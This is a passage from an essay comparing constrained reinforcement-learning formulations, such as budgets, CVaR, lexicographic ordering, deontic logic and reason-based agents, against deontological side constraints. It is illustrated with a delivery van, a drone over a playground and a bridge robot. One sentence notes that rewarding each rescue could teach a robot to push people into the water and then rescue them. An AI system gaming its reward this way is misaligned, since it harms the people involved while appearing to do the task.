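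They therefore train a second neural network that gives each state its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. Earlier attempts at this were unstable. Even a single multiplier tends to swing, because it lags behind changes in the policy, and a network makes the swings worse. When the network raises the price at a hazard, it also raises it at safe states nearby, and later training can make it forget the price of a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts at once while the multiplier catches up, and train the network towards

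$$\lambda_{k+1}(x)=\max\bigl(\lambda_k(x)+\rho\,F^{\pi}(x),\,0\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. They report better safety and reward than earlier methods. Their model assumes, though, that an action in a given state always has the same result, so they do not have to decide what a limit on every state means when chance plays a part.

Rao and colleagues let an adversary disturb the agent's movements. Their learner scores each option by roughly the smaller of its task value and its safety value, instead of using the weighted sum, so no amount of expected reward can raise an option's score above its safety value. In theory, the resulting policy always stays safe. In their tests with neural networks, violations were close to zero but still occurred.

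Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of a run. Their safety signal is positive when the agent is safe and negative when it is not, and they require

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\min_t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]>0.$$

Nobody has to choose a budget, and ten safe crossings cannot make up for an unsafe one on the same day. But the expectation averages over days. Suppose the signal's lowest value is 2 on a day when the van waits and $-1$ on a day when it pushes through. If the van is late on 5% of days, it can push through at every crossing on those days and still score $0.95\times2-0.05=1.85$. The paper's algorithm is stricter than this formula, because in each state it considers only actions whose expected minimum is above zero. That filter would stop the van at the crossing, but it would still allow an action with a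 30% chance of a violation if the other 70% were safe enough.

### Ranking the objectives

A small unavoidable risk can leave the strict limits with no permitted policy, as it did with a zero budget. Suppose that at each crossing there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone steps out in front of the van even if it waits, and that this counts as a cost of 1. The mean rises by only 0.001 a day and the chance of a bad day by about 0.1 percentage points, so some policies still satisfy the mean, CVaR and chance limits. But no way of driving the route satisfies the rule of at most two a day. That rule is an almost-sure limit, so it must hold with probability 1, and three such incidents in one day are possible, though they would happen only about once in eight billion days.

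A lexicographic ordering always leaves a policy. It ranks the objectives as a dictionary ranks letters, so that the second matters only where the first is tied:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}J_c(\pi').$$

The van never pushes through, and if all ways of waiting are equally safe, it chooses the quickest. If they aren't, it chooses the safest, even if the difference in risk is tiny and every delivery is late. Lee-Stronach described this low-risk problem. Treating small differences in risk as ties would address it but bring back a threshold. The ordering also minimizes total violations, so the van would push through once now to avoid doing so twice later. The ordering therefore fails Scheffler's test, even though no reward can outweigh a violation.

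### Obligations written in logic

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to state a machine's duties separately from its reward. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It earns reward for arriving and loses some for every step on the way. The quickest route crosses a children's playground, and the designers want the drone to meet this obligation:

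$$\text{ought to ensure that}\quad\Pr(\text{never enters the playground})\ge0.75.$$

The wind pushes the drone off course on 30% of its moves. No policy can avoid the playground with probability above 0.998, so none can satisfy an absolute ban.

The drone's reward-maximizing policy had an expected utility of 142 and almost never avoided the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried several ways of changing it. The best one improved the probability of compliance whenever that probability was below 0.75 and improved utility whenever it was above. Utility settled at almost 120, so the obligation reduced it by about 15%. The probability of compliance stayed around 0.75. Like an agent that uses its whole cost budget, the drone violated the obligation about as often as it was allowed to, flying over the playground on about a quarter of its trips.

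Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish their problem from a CMDP because the probability of reaching a place is not a discounted cost. They are right, but the difference is small for this obligation. If the drone incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 only the first time it enters the playground on a trip, its expected cost is the probability of entering, and the obligation is a budget of 0.25 on that cost.

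Designers can express more in logic than this one formula. They can state conditions, such as that the drone may cross the playground only if it has visited a checkpoint. They can also state duties that apply once another duty has been broken, such as ordering medicine if the cabinet that should be full is empty. And they can check whether a given reward would lead an agent to behave as required. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did this for a model with 50,000 states, and each check they list took under half a minute.

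In their logic, an obligation rests on expected utility. Its name is Expected Act Utilitarianism, and its central definition is:

$$\text{the agent ought to ensure }A\iff\text{every optimal action guarantees }A.$$

An action is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility, assuming the best choices afterwards. A second version of the definition replaces optimal actions with optimal policies. In Nozick's sheriff case, if the utility is $-1$ for every innocent person killed, framing the man has a value of $-1$ and refraining has a value of $-10$, so under either version the sheriff ought to frame him. The logic's verdicts come from the utility it is given. "Deontic" means only that a logic deals with obligation, not that the obligations are deontological.

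The definition fits the drone example oddly, because the drone's optimal policy takes it over the playground, and so by the definition it has no obligation to avoid the playground. The designers make the drone comply by imposing the condition inside the "ought" as a constraint, without using the definition of "ought".

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) suppose that every obligation has an underlying reward $R_d$, separate from the ordinary one, and that meeting the obligation means acting optimally for $R_d$. The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most ordinary reward among those that are best for $R_d$. This is in effect a lexicographic ordering with duty first. But nobody has written $R_d$ down. Makarova and Abbas suspect that for some obligations no reward attached to single steps would work. Someone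 would then have to decide directly which whole histories are best, and would need a logical formula to do it. They admit that this is circular, since obligations were supposed to come from utilities.

I think either the formula or the utility is basic. If the formula is basic, its content determines whether the constraint is deontological. "Never push through" would be, but "avoid the playground three times in four" would not. If the utility is basic, duty is a kind of maximizing, and Scheffler's paradox returns. Makarova and Abbas mention a deontic logic that other researchers built without utilities, so the formal language does not require us to treat the utility as basic.

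Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and changes one action at a time, keeping only changes that preserve compliance. It can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves. Adding random exploration helped, but on one small grid problem the best setting found the best permitted policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

### Agents that act on reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, wants machines that neither maximize a moral score nor follow a fixed moral theory. Her test case is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. It could collide with people on the bridge and knock them into dangerous water, and other people may already be in the water and need rescuing.

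Dargasz first models the delivery robot's problem as a CMDP with one cost for pushing someone into the water and another for letting someone drown. Setting both limits to zero could rule out every action when the only path to a drowning person is blocked. Setting a zero limit on pushing and a small positive limit on drowning gives priority to avoiding direct harm. But Dargasz doubts that rescue is a constraint at all, because a robot that sees someone drowning should stop delivering its parcel and take up a different task.

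She also argues that CMDPs of the kind she describes fail to capture duties with no deadline. If people in the water cannot get out but will not drown, the robot must rescue them eventually, and no finite delay proves that it never will. She is right about limits on single steps, but a limit on the undiscounted total can do better. If every step that someone spends in the water has a cost of 1, any finite budget forces an eventual rescue with probability 1, because a positive probability of waiting forever would make the expected cost infinite. But the budget also sets a maximum average delay, which was not part of the duty.

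Her alternative starts from rules that link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off". When two obligations conflict, the agent follows the one with the higher priority. It learns the rules and their order from a "moral judge", who tells it after a mistake which reason it should have acted on. A filter enforces the prohibitions by blocking actions, and a separately trained network carries out rescues.

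If the rule against pushing has priority, this agent passes Scheffler's test, because the rule applies when someone is standing on the bridge, regardless of how many people others will push. But in Dargasz's main example, the judge teaches the opposite priority, and the robot knocks one person into the water to reach another. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, though Nozick would not. An architecture built on reasons can therefore include a side constraint but does not provide one by itself.

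A fixed order also ignores numbers and probabilities. The robot gives rescue the same priority whether the person is likely to drown in the next minute or the next hour. Dargasz considers this a notable limitation and suggests letting the agent fulfil a duty "well enough", defined by a threshold on expected results. She says such thresholds are themselves ethical choices. A badly chosen reward can also still teach the wrong behaviour. She trained the rescue network with a reward for clearing the water of people, because rewarding each rescue would probably have taught it to push people in and pull them out again.

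The table applies four tests to these approaches. "Risk" means that every available option has some small chance of causing the harm in question.

| Formulation | Forbids each act or limits a total? | Allows violations by chance? | Can other conduct pay for a violation now? | Leaves a permitted policy under risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive expected-cost budget | Limits a total | Yes | Yes, past, future or in other episodes | Yes, if the budget covers the least possible risk |
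| CVaR limit | Limits the average total of the worst episodes | Yes | Yes, as above | Yes, if the limit is high enough |
| Chance constraint | Limits how many episodes go wrong | Yes, up to $\delta$ | Yes, restraint in other episodes | Yes, if $\delta$ is high enough |
| Almost-sure budget | Limits each episode's total | Only within the budget | Yes, within the episode | Only if the worst possible luck stays within the budget |
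| Anytime budget | Limits each running total | Only within the budget | Yes, but credit must come first | Only if the worst possible luck stays within the budget |
| Zero cost at every step | Forbids each act | No | No | Not if the rule forbids any chance of harm |
| Lexicographic, harm first | Minimizes a total | Only as far as the minimum requires | Yes, if it lowers the total | Always |
| Logical formula with a probability threshold | Depends on the formula; the drone's limits how many trips go wrong | Yes, up to the threshold | Yes, for the drone, restraint on other trips | Yes, if the threshold is achievable |
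| Reason-based, prohibition first | Forbids each act | Only if the filter misses one | No | Depends on how much risk the filter counts as a violation |
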